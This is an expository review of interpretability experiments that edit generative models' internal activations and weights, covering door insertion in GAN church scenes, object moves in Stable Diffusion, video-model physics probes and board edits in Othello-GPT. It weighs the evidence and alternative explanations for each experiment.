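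An older experiment on bedrooms switched off many more units. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, marked 52 windows by hand in generated bedrooms and trained a classifier to recognize them from activations near the end of the generator. They then switched off all 200 units that raised the classifier's score for a window. In new pictures, most of the windows disappeared and other objects took their place. Even unedited, the generator could draw bedrooms without windows, since one of its sequences shows a windowless room gradually acquiring a giant window. Its design and the edited layer differ from those in *GAN Dissection*, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that windows survived in the later experiment because too few units were switched off, not because a generated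 bedroom has to have a window. The appeal to building codes is also weak because a photograph of a bedroom need not include the wall with the window.

It is also unclear whether an object defines a scene by nearly always appearing in it or by distinguishing it from other scenes. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, trained one generator on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms together, and changed its input so that a living room gradually became a bedroom and then a dining room. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and beds turned into tables and chairs, while most ceilings and floors stayed the same. Every room has a floor, so a floor does not distinguish one type of room from another, whereas a bed does. Chairs may define a conference room in both senses. A window hardly distinguishes a bedroom from a living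 room, so it could define a bedroom only in the first sense. A fair test of the proposed rule would compare objects that have equally many units and are equally common in the photographs, to see whether the ones that define the scene are still harder to remove.

The follow-up also tested church scenes, where switching off the 20 units that best matched trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator represents more of the scene than it shows, including parts of a building behind a tree. But the later layers might instead fill the gap with whatever suits the surrounding wall once the tree signal is gone. A probe could help decide between these explanations. If it could predict from the unedited activations which windows the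 ablation would reveal, the generator would have computed them in advance.

### Inserting doors one location at a time

For the insertion test, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 to their average door values at a single location and left everything else unchanged. The same edit had different effects at different locations. At most locations, no door appeared. Where a door already existed, the edit could make it larger. New doors on buildings had a size, orientation, material and color that suited the wall. When the researchers grouped the results by what the picture originally showed at the edited location, they found that doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was a window or brickwork, but not on trees or in the sky.

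The 20 units seem to signal only that a door belongs at a location, and the later layers work out its appearance from the surroundings. Because the doors vary, the units do not hold a stored picture of a door that later layers copy. The dependence on surroundings could also explain why some locations get no door.

In the follow-up, Bau and colleagues repeated the test with different units and a different strength. They took the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors, without the search for causal effect, and set each one to a level that it exceeds only 1% of the time. They applied the edit at every location in 10,000 pictures, 640,000 insertions in all, and counted the new door pixels. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially over an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The pattern therefore does not depend on one particular way of choosing the units.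 On the project page for *GAN Dissection*, however, they write that door units in the sky or on a tree "typically" have no effect, which leaves room for exceptions.

To see what happens to the signal after layer 4, Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at a sample of locations and measured how much each later layer changed. They divided each unit's change by its usual level of activity to make the layers comparable, then averaged the results within each layer. A small change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the network and was largest at layer 12. By layer 14, the last before the pixel colors, the change was larger for edits near buildings than for edits near trees or sky. Since the inserted values were the same everywhere, the difference must come from how the later layers combine them with the surrounding activations. The claim that later layers can prevent a door from appearing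 is based on this result.

The tracing does not explain how the later layers suppress the signal for a door. Part of the analysis compares edits that visibly changed the picture with edits that did not. The final layers determine the picture directly, so visible changes would almost have to go with larger changes in those layers, whatever the mechanism. To find the mechanism, a researcher would have to intervene again, for example by restoring particular later units to their activations from before the edit and checking whether a door then appears in the sky. Bau and colleagues list how the suppression works among the questions they could not answer, along with why a door can't go in the sky.

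### From a missing door to a rule

Public descriptions of the result were less cautious than the original paper. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Teaching AI to create visuals with more common sense*, credits the system with "simple rules about the relationships between objects". The follow-up is also more confident, concluding that the generator has learned a computational structure that prevents nonsensical output such as a door in the sky or in a tree.

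The insertion test is better evidence for this than ordinary pictures would be. A generator may leave an object out of its pictures because the object is hard to draw, not because of a rule about where it belongs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found that Progressive GANs for churches and bedrooms, the same family as *GAN Dissection*'s church generator, draw fewer people than their training photographs contain and omit large human figures altogether. In the insertion test, the experimenters know that the generator can draw doors and that the inserted signal works elsewhere in the same scene, but they do not know whether it can draw a door without a wall around it.

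It is also unclear why training would produce a veto. Training affects how the later layers respond to activations that the earlier layers actually produce, and an unedited generator may never produce a strong door signal in the middle of the sky. Perhaps the earlier layers sometimes activate door units in the wrong place, and training adjusts the later layers to suppress the effect. One could test this without any edit by counting how often door units are strongly active at sky or tree locations in ordinary generated pictures. If this happens often, training has had the opportunity to make the later layers suppress misplaced doors. If it almost never happens, the missing door may be an accident of how those layers respond to a combination of activations that rarely occurred in training.

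The way the experimenters selected the door units creates a further problem. Most locations in a church scene are useless for the search, so the experimenters took half their sample from places that already had a door and half from places that would gain one if the edit set all 512 units to their door values. The search therefore found the units that best control doors where a door is possible, and k is an average over places where a door is present. Starting a door in the sky might take other units or higher values, or might also require switching off the units that represent sky. The follow-up avoids the search, but it too selects units by their match with doors in ordinary pictures, where doors are on buildings.

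The score depends on the segmentation model, which learned from ordinary photographs. According to the follow-up, its average IoU with human labels was only 23.4% for objects. It can do worse on strange pictures. When Bau and colleagues applied it to distorted images from an older bedroom generator, it detected sky, ground and buildings. It might also mislabel a door hanging in the air, in which case the experimenters would record no door where a person would see one. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the changes in layer 14 were also smaller near sky and trees, and that measurement does not involve the segmentation model.

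### Four explanations for the empty sky

If the missing door is real, at least four explanations are possible:

- **A rule about objects.** The later layers draw a door only if it would be part of a building.
- **A dependence on local texture.** The later layers turn a door signal into a door only where there is brick, a window frame or something similar nearby, whether or not it belongs to a building.
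- **Too weak a dose.** The 20 edited units can't outweigh the other 492 at the same location, which still represent sky.
- **A dependence on position.** The later layers do not draw doors near the top of the picture, whatever is there.

When a scene generator does not draw a door in the sky, the door signal may be too weak, or a rule may exclude doors there. Suppose the door signal has strength d, the sky signal has strength s, and a later unit draws a door with strength max(0, d − s). At d = 4, the door has strength 3 on a wall, where s = 1, and 0 in the sky, where s = 6. Doubling d to 8 produces a door of strength 2 in the sky, so the context made the door harder to draw but did not prevent it. Now suppose the later unit instead computes d × b, where b is 1 on a building and 0 elsewhere. No value of d will then produce a door in the sky. Both networks draw a door on the wall and none in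 the sky at d = 4, so an experimenter has to vary d to tell them apart.

Other edits would help to separate the remaining explanations. The table gives the outcome that each one predicts if it is the only cause.

| Test | Rule about objects | Local texture | Weak dose | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the same 20 units in the sky | No door | No door | Door | No door |
| Draw a patch of brick in the sky, then insert a door on it | No door | Door | Possibly a door | No door |
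| Insert a door on a building that reaches the top of the picture | Door | Door | Door | No door |

The first test would also need equally strong edits to random units as a control. The second test is the most relevant to a claim about rules. If the generator draws a door on a floating patch of brick, it has learned that doors go with brick. That association is enough to produce sensible churches, but it is not a rule about buildings.

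Position is a serious possibility because these generators encode it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, which alone wouldn't distinguish the top of a picture from the bottom, but the zeros that pad the edges of the grid provide information about position. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, removed the padding from a Progressive GAN for faces, and an error measure that compares generated images with real ones rose from 4.1 to 8.5. Adding explicit information about position lowered it to 5.7. A church generator could therefore use the fact that the sky is at the top of the picture. But position alone can't explain why the generator doesn't draw doors on trees, since trees often stand beside buildings at the same height. It could explain at most part of the result in the sky.

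The best evidence on dose comes from *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (Herdt and Maass, 2024). Herdt and Maass replaced all the units at a location, instead of a selected group, by copying the complete set of activations from a place where a generator had drawn some structure and pasting it elsewhere. They contrast their method with the failure to paint a door into the sky, and report that replacing every unit lets them paint structures "into any context". They demonstrated this on a generator of microscope images of stained tissue. Once fully trained, that generator normally draws each image in a single stain, but pasting activations from differently stained tissue produced images with more than one. The later layers did not enforce the single-stain pattern found in the generator's ordinary output.

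The tissue result makes it more likely that the 492 unedited units help prevent doors from appearing in the sky, but it does not settle the church case. Herdt and Maass did not count doors in skies, and a mixture of stains may be easier to draw than a door without a wall. Their church generator also had a different design, in which additional inputs enter after the edited layer and affect what appears, and they warn that painting is less reliable in such generators. *GAN Dissection* already used an edit in its search that sets all 512 units to their door values, and it notes that this tends to produce the object strongly. A direct test would be to apply that edit across the sky and compare the results with those of the 20-unit edit. If doors appeared, that would show that the later layers can draw a door in the sky, and that the sky signal left in place by the smaller edit had prevented it.

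## Diffusion and video generators: depth, rewritten associations and motion

The church generator generates an image in a single pass, so an edit at layer 4 always has the same number of later layers to affect. Diffusion models, the usual design for newer image and video generators, run one network many times on the same image, so a researcher also has to choose which run to intervene in.

During training, a program mixes real images with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To create an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a second network expands into pixels at the end. A text prompt influences every step through the network's attention layers.

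Many video models use a variant called flow matching. If x₀ is noise, x₁ is a finished image or video, and t runs from 0 to 1, the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, and each generation step of length Δ adds Δv to the latent.

Suppose the whole latent is one number x, which ends at 1 if the picture shows an object on the right and at −1 if the object is on the left. The network predicts an end value of 1 whenever x is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, and the velocity is (predicted end value − x)/(1 − t). Starting from 0.05, x reaches 1 in ten equal steps from t = 0 to t = 1. If a researcher forces the prediction to −1 at the first step only, x drops by 0.105 to −0.055, so the network predicts −1 at every later step and the object ends up on the left. If the researcher instead forces the prediction to −1 only at the sixth step,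 when x has reached 0.525, x drops by 0.305 to 0.22. This is still positive, so the object ends up on the right.

An early edit can redirect the whole run because each step's result is the next step's input. A late edit has to overcome a layout that is already in the latent. If it fails, the result can look like the blocked attempts to add doors to the sky, although no rule blocked this edit.

### Moving an object in Stable Diffusion

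In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion, which was trained without explicit depth information, represents the depth of a scene. They generated 1,000 images from different prompts, using 15 steps for each, and kept 617 after removing corrupted or otherwise unsuitable ones. They labeled the images with two existing vision models, one to mark the main foreground object and the other to estimate the relative depth of every pixel.

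The experimenters then trained linear probes on the network's self-attention layers, separately for each layer and step. They scored the foreground probe with the Dice coefficient, which for a predicted region A and a labelled region B is

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

At the last step the probes reached an average Dice score of 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for a network with random weights. For two regions of equal size, the Dice score is the share of each that lies inside the other. The depth error was 0.47, compared with 0.95.

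The probes did almost as well at step 5, when the picture was still very noisy, with a Dice score of 0.84 and a depth error of 0.53. At that step, the same kind of probe on the network that converts latents into pixels had a Dice score of only 0.15 and a depth error of 0.96. The diffusion network had therefore computed a layout that was hard to read from the noisy latent alone.

To test whether the network uses this layout, Chen and colleagues moved the foreground object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction in a 512-pixel-wide picture. They then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, without changing the prompt or the starting noise. They edited the layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three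 steps.

| Measure (median over 1,855 edits) | Original image against shifted target | Edited image against shifted target |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground overlap (Dice; higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

The images only partly followed the edits. An unedited object already overlapped its shifted mask considerably, so the relevant result is the rise in overlap from 0.46 to 0.69 after editing. The comparison did not include equally large random edits, but there is no reason to expect a random edit to move an object toward one particular position out of several.

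Timing mattered here much as it did in the one-number example. Editing more than five steps for the foreground, or more than three for depth, had almost no additional effect. Edits made only in later steps could not effectively move the object.

These edits change a state, the layout of the scene, and every new layout was ordinary. In a smaller demonstration, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a rule. They copied an object's shape to another place in the depth map, and a second object appeared there in the picture. When they increased the copied shape's depth, the second object moved into the background, but they had first shrunk its outline by hand to keep the scene consistent with perspective. Leaving the outline at full size would have shown whether the network draws a much larger object far away, shrinks it, or returns it to the foreground.

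### Rewriting an association in the weights

Editing activations changes one picture at a time. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues instead changed a generator's weights, so that every later picture followed a different rule. They worked with GANs, including ones that generate pictures of churches and kitchens.

Their method treats a layer as an associative memory, a store that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the vector of activations that enters the layer at one location, and it represents a context, such as the top of a tower. The value v is the pattern of activations that the layer produces there, which later layers turn into a shape. If W is the layer's weight matrix, then

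v ≈ Wk

The experimenters want a chosen key k\* to return a new value v\*, with as little change as possible to the values of all other keys. For a purely linear layer, the solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k\* and C = KKᵀ

The columns of K are the keys the layer already handles. The vector Λ sets how much each output changes, and d determines which keys the change affects. The update has rank one, meaning every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

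The matrix C⁻¹ limits how much the edit changes the values for similar contexts. Suppose a tower top has the key (1, 1), a wall has the key (1, 0), and the weights are (1, 2), so the tower top returns 3 and the wall returns 1. We want the tower top to return 7 without changing the wall's value. Adding a multiple of the tower top's own key to the weights would change both values, because the two keys overlap. Here C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives d = (0, 1). With Λ = 4, the new weights are (1, 6), so the tower top returns 7 and the wall still returns 1. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so the edit can't leave all the other values exactly unchanged. Real layers are also not purely linear, so Bau and colleagues keep the update in this form and find Λ by optimization.

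To specify a change, a user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the change should apply. In the church generator, the experimenters replaced domes with spires or trees and checked 10,000 pictures with a segmentation model. The update correctly changed 92% of dome pixels in the spire test and 49% in the tree test. Retraining all the weights on the same examples correctly changed only 41% and 10%, and altered the rest of the picture much more.

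The towers topped with trees are unlike anything in the training photographs, so the later layers don't suppress every unfamiliar combination. One reason may be that the update replaces the layer's whole output pattern, whereas the door experiment changed only a few units. The lower success rate for trees could mean that later layers partly suppressed them, or that the new value worked better on some towers than others.

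In the kitchen generator, adding a window to a wall normally makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the windows were bright, and set out to swap the reflections within each pair. After a rank-one update to one layer, adding windows made the reflections dimmer, as their sample kitchens illustrate.

The result suggests that the link between windows and reflections passes through that layer in a form that a researcher can change without altering the windows or tables themselves. It does not show that the layer stored the rule. If an earlier layer worked out how bright each tabletop should be and this layer only passed the result on, reversing the result here would have the same effect. A small edit also doesn't prove that the rule was a shallow association, since changing one sign in a program that calculates reflections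 from the laws of optics would also invert them. It would be more informative to test whether the inversion extends to lamps, which were not part of the edit. If it did, the generator would probably be using a shared calculation for light sources.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Researchers first tested video models for physical rules using only the models' outputs. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated scenes of colored shapes. In the simplest experiments, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curved path. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the ball's velocity, and generated the rest. The researchers then compared velocities in the generated videos with the simulator's.

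For constant motion within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. When the ball's size or speed was outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but not outside it.

Kang and colleagues also examined what the models did instead of following the law of inertia. Given a slow ball, a model trained only on speeds between 2.5 and 4 generated a video in which the ball sped up toward that range. A model also trained on mirrored videos sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. When its first frames showed a blue ball or a red square, it turned the ball into a square and the square into a ball in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalization, meaning the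 model imitates the most similar training example. Color counted most toward similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape.

The models did better when familiar objects appeared in new combinations. In scenes with four objects from a set of eight types, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, so the improvement might come partly from the extra data. Models also handled unfamiliar speeds that fell within a small gap between familiar ones.

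These results date from 2024 and come from small models in a very simple world. They also don't show why a slow ball speeds up in the generated video. The network may never have represented the ball's speed correctly, or its middle layers may represent the low speed while later layers, trained only on fast balls, turn it into fast motion. Both would produce the same video, so a first way to tell them apart would be to probe the middle layers for speed.

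Other output tests have the same limitation. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks generated videos against five physical laws, such as the rule that solid objects do not pass through each other. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behavior but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A model whose videos break a law doesn't enforce it reliably, but it may still represent the quantities that the law relates.

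### What video models represent but do not show

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found signs of such hidden information. They paired videos of impossible events, such as an object vanishing or changing shape, with matching videos of possible ones. They then ran the generation process backward from each video to approximate the internal states that would have produced it. Linear probes on one model, a small version of Wan, distinguished possible from impossible videos with 81% accuracy. Probes on the compressed videos that serve as the model's input performed at chance.

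To test which layers matter, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer's output at every generation step and measured how far their probes' plausibility score for the resulting video fell. In Wan, noise in the early layers did the most damage, while the probes had worked best much later, at layer 22 of 30. That mismatch is not very informative, because damage to an early layer disturbs everything after it, including processing unrelated to physics. The score also comes from a probe instead of a direct check of the motion. Esmati and colleagues describe the causal evidence as partial.

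In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more selective ablation. They studied how the same Wan model generates a bouncing basketball, mostly with a single prompt. An attention layer consists of several parallel parts called heads, some of which connect places in the video to words in the prompt. In the first steps of generation, these heads linked the word "basketball" to several candidate places in each frame. By about step 5 of 50, most linked it to a single path.

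Switching off a small group of heads that followed this path closely and had a large estimated effect made the ball's trajectory collapse. Switching off many other heads changed the ball's size but hardly affected its motion. Li and colleagues suggest that physical errors arise when an implausible position settles first. The model's attention weakens with distance, so a better position farther away in the next frame gets too little weight. They report that reducing this weakening makes the videos more plausible. If they are right, some of these errors come from how the model coordinates frames, and more knowledge of physics might not prevent them.

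### Reversing a rolling ball

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct edit of a physical quantity. The study used simulated videos with known speeds, directions and gravity to examine three large video models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. Linear probes could read these quantities from the activations at the object's location, which made up only 1–2% of the tokens. Gravity was an especially good test because the compressed video carried little information about it at any single moment, so the network had to combine several frames.

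For the intervention, they chose 52 random starting points from which each model generated a ball rolling left. During the first 10 of 40 steps, they turned the activations in one layer about a quarter of the way toward the probe's direction for rightward motion. They kept the same prompt, which allowed the ball to leave on either side. Using such a prompt addresses a problem raised in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

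| Share of left-rolling balls that rolled right | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward the rightward direction | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt that asks for rightward motion, no push | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push the opposite way | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edit therefore changed the motion more often than the prompt did, though in fewer than half of the cases. The opposite push should have left the balls rolling left, but only 77%, 50% and 33% of the videos still showed a clear leftward path. In the rest, the motion was ambiguous, vertical or too unreliable for the tracking software to classify. The pushes were evidently strong enough to disrupt many videos, so a random push of equal strength would have been a useful additional control.

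The edit worked only with a separate direction for each token. Adding one averaged vector to every token either had no effect or ruined the video, probably because the ball occupies so few tokens. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer speed, gravity or any other quantity. Motion direction may also be hard to edit because it is spread over many dimensions. In video encoders, which analyze videos but do not generate them, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues found that changing it required coordinated edits to dozens of dimensions (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026).

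Rolling left and rolling right both obey physical laws, so the experiment shows control over a state but does not test a law. Kneifl and colleagues make the same distinction about their probes, which decode physical states but do not show whether the law relating those states holds.

A collision would provide a test. When two balls of equal mass collide head-on without losing energy, they exchange velocities, so if the first moves at speed 2 and the second is at rest, the second leaves at speed 2. Raising the first ball's represented speed to 3 before the impact should make the second leave at 3. Liu and Chen tested consequences of this kind by editing velocities, but in a small network that calculates each moment in turn.

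A video diffusion model processes all the frames together, so its activations for the early frames can already contain information about the later ones. In the collision videos, Kneifl and colleagues used a probe to partly recover a ball's speed after the impact from activations for the frames before it. For Wan, the probe was 80% as accurate on these frames as on the later ones. An edit to the early frames would therefore compete with an outcome the model already represents, and would probably have to come in the first few denoising steps, before the path settles.

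## Othello: changing a disc on the internal board

A board game allows a stricter test than a generated video because the rules determine exactly which moves an edit should make legal or illegal. Othello-GPT, the transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of moves, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. Each token starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn even that d3 is next to d4 from the games. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers for each move.

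The version trained on synthetic games almost never gives its top score to an illegal move. A stricter measure is the total probability it assigns to all illegal moves, which Cao and colleagues found grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. If the network is accurate because it tracks the board, then editing its activations to change one disc should make its predicted moves match the altered board.

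### The probe and the edit

Li and colleagues trained probes to output, for each square, the probabilities that it is black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for the same probes on a network with random weights. The experimenters then gave the probe a hidden layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here x is the residual stream at the latest move, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns three scores into probabilities. This nonlinear probe's error rate fell from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7, but stayed near 26% on the random network.

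To change a disc, they applied gradient descent to the activations, repeating this step:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the edited board and α is the step size. L is the cross-entropy loss, which for one square is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the desired color. If the desired color is black, the loss is 3.5 when the probe gives black a probability of 3%, and 0.05 when it gives 95%. The optimizer has no access to the legal moves. It changes only the board that the probe reads, and the rest of the network computes the effect on the predicted moves.

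A single edit is unlikely to last because it changes the stream only at the latest move, and the next layer's attention can still read the streams at earlier moves, which carry information about the original game. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit after every layer from 4 through 8. Starting in the earliest layers worked less well because the model has not yet formed a reliable board there. Starting in the deepest layers changed the board that the probe read but left too little computation to change the predicted moves, which suggests that the edits do not simply write new moves into the output.

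### One edit on a small board

Suppose Black opens on f5 and White replies on d6, which turns the disc on d5 white. It is Black's turn, and the occupied part of the board looks like this:

| | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | |
| **4** | | White | Black | |
| **5** | | White | Black | Black |
| **6** | | White | | |
| **7** | | | | |

Black has five legal moves, c3, c4, c5, c6 and c7, each of which traps one white disc against a black disc on e4 or e5. If an edit turns d5 black inside the network without changing the list of moves played, c5 and c6 should become illegal, because both depended on a white disc on d5. Moves d3 and d7 should become legal, because the white disc on d4 now has a black disc below it and the white disc on d6 has one above it. Moves c3, c4 and c7 should stay legal.

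To score an edit, Li and colleagues take as many of the model's top moves as there are legal moves on the edited board, here five. They add the number of illegal moves among these to the number of legal moves left out. A model unaffected by the edit would still rank c3 to c7 highest, which includes two illegal moves (c5 and c6) and leaves out two legal ones (d3 and d7), for a total of four errors. To score zero, it has to rank d3 and d7 above c5, c6 and every other illegal square.

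No legal game leads to this edited board. Every move flips at least one adjacent disc, so a disc that has just been placed always has a neighbor of the same color. White must have played d6 last, since it is the only white disc outside the center, but after the edit every disc next to it is black.

### Boards that legal play cannot reach

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones.

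| Average errors per edit | No edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The baseline is the unedited model's moves, scored against the edited board. A random edit of equal strength would have been a useful further control, but it could hardly produce the right set of moves repeatedly. The result fits the definition of a causal world model well.

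Unlike the failed attempts to put a door in the sky, these edits work even when the changed disc makes the whole board impossible. The later layers of Othello-GPT compute the legal moves for whatever board the edit creates, and these edits show no sign of a check on whether that board could have arisen in a game.

Even on an unreachable board, the patterns that determine legality can be familiar. Each edit changes a single disc, and a move's legality depends only on the lines of squares that run out from it. In the example, d3 becomes legal because of a white disc on d4 and a black disc on d5, a pattern that occurs constantly in ordinary games. A network that had learned many separate rules for such lines could pass this test as easily as one that had learned a general rule, so the edits don't show how the network computes legality.

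The network does counteract the edits at first. In one case that Li and colleagues traced layer by layer, the first edit flipped a disc, but after the next layer the probe read its original color again. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the network no longer reversed it. Self-repair explains this better than a rejection of impossible boards. The moves already played still imply the original color, and attention can restore that information whether or not the edited board is possible. If the layers were rejecting impossible boards, the edits that produced unreachable boards should have failed more often.

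### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board in a linear form. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Earlier linear probes had performed poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, and their results had suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

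A small calculation shows why this matters. Let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. For a given disc, let m be 1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's color is

color = m × t

Suppose the network stores m along one direction and t along another. The color is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, and no weighted sum of the two can represent that. A linear probe for color therefore fails even though the network holds all the information, while a probe with a hidden layer succeeds because it can multiply m and t.

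With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probe's 98.7%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the probes against a baseline that predicts the board from where players placed their discs, without working out any flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and yours closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

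The new code also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the probe's direction for mine, yours or empty on the chosen square. To turn d5 black in the example, one would push toward "mine", because it is Black's turn. Over 1,000 flips, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. A push along a known direction is less likely than an optimizer to find an unusual activation that happens to work.

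Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it for one of these discs should undo the flip, and doing so lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing the internal board also worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. By then, however, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board.

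If the model's code for every square depends on whose turn it is, changing the represented turn should swap "mine" and "yours" across the whole board. Baldwin tested this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, using a similar model trained on 5 million synthetic games. When Baldwin pushed layer 1 toward "Black to play", the middle layers rebuilt the board with most, but not all, discs swapped. In Baldwin's example, the model gave high probability to nearly the right set of moves, plus two illegal ones. The model's representation of the board therefore depends partly on the represented turn, which editing a single disc could not have revealed.

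Chawla and colleagues repeated the vector edits in models trained on two sets of rules at once. In one variant, a player may move next to any disc of the same color, and flanked discs disappear instead of flipping. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello changed the internal board in this variant nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant itself. The network apparently represents the state of a square in much the same way under both sets of rules, even though the legal moves from a given board differ.

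### Where the network uses the board

Several researchers have edited one layer at a time to find out which layers use the internal board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) took two possible moves from the same position and edited the activations after one so that they encoded the board after the other. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers did not affect the choice of move, even though a linear probe could still read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The network has probably finished using the board by those layers.

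Hazineh and colleagues also trained a one-layer network. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing that board did not change its moves in the expected way. They conclude that such a shallow network does not use its board. That may be right, but the test could hardly have had a different result, because the edit comes after the only layer that could have turned a board into moves. A four-layer network with a single attention head per layer behaved much like the full model.

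Middle-layer edits can succeed even if the board is spread across several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers gradually work out the board, while several also use what is already there. They point out that even in the original experiment, editing one layer had some effect, and that controlling the board may require editing more layers than are needed to read it.

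Baldwin's most drastic edit replaced the whole residual stream after one layer with a vector calculated from another game's board, which erased everything else the network had computed at that position. In roughly 28,000 such edits, the model made the fewest errors when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. After earlier replacements, the model mostly reverted to the original game. Later replacements lacked other information the network needed by then. In Baldwin's example of a replacement after layer 4, the model still clearly separated legal moves from illegal ones, so the board carries most of the information the middle layers pass on for this purpose.

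Smaller edits can also go wrong. When Baldwin flipped the disc on a corner square, the probe showed that its diagonal neighbor had flipped too, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The model then gave a low probability to a move that was legal on the intended board. Its moves still fitted the board with both discs flipped, so scoring them against the intended board understates how closely the model follows its internal board. Overlap matters more when changing many squares by adding their vectors together, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) proposes. Baldwin considered it infeasible to flip ten or more discs at once with such local edits.

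### Seven language models, without edits

The experiments above all used small transformers built for the purpose. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not the model had been pretrained on ordinary text. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they made errors in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases.

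Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear map could align one model's activations with another's, and they found high similarity, up to 97%. They did not edit activations or train probes to read the board. In the examples they display, the square whose vector was closest to that of the model's top move was also next to that move on the board. They regard these results as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes and edits.

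The alignment test seems to be weak evidence that the models share an accurate internal board. They had trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games their top moves were illegal 24% to 38% of the time. Models that play this badly can hardly share an accurate board. Their activations may be similar simply because they process the same list of moves, and neighboring squares may have similar vectors because players often use them at similar points in a game. The study extends the finding about legal play to larger models, but it doesn't show that an internal board determines their moves.

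### The model trained on championship games

The version of Othello-GPT trained on about 140,000 championship games makes more illegal moves than the version trained on synthetic games, and its internal board is harder to read. The best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% on the championship model, compared with 1.7% on the synthetic one.

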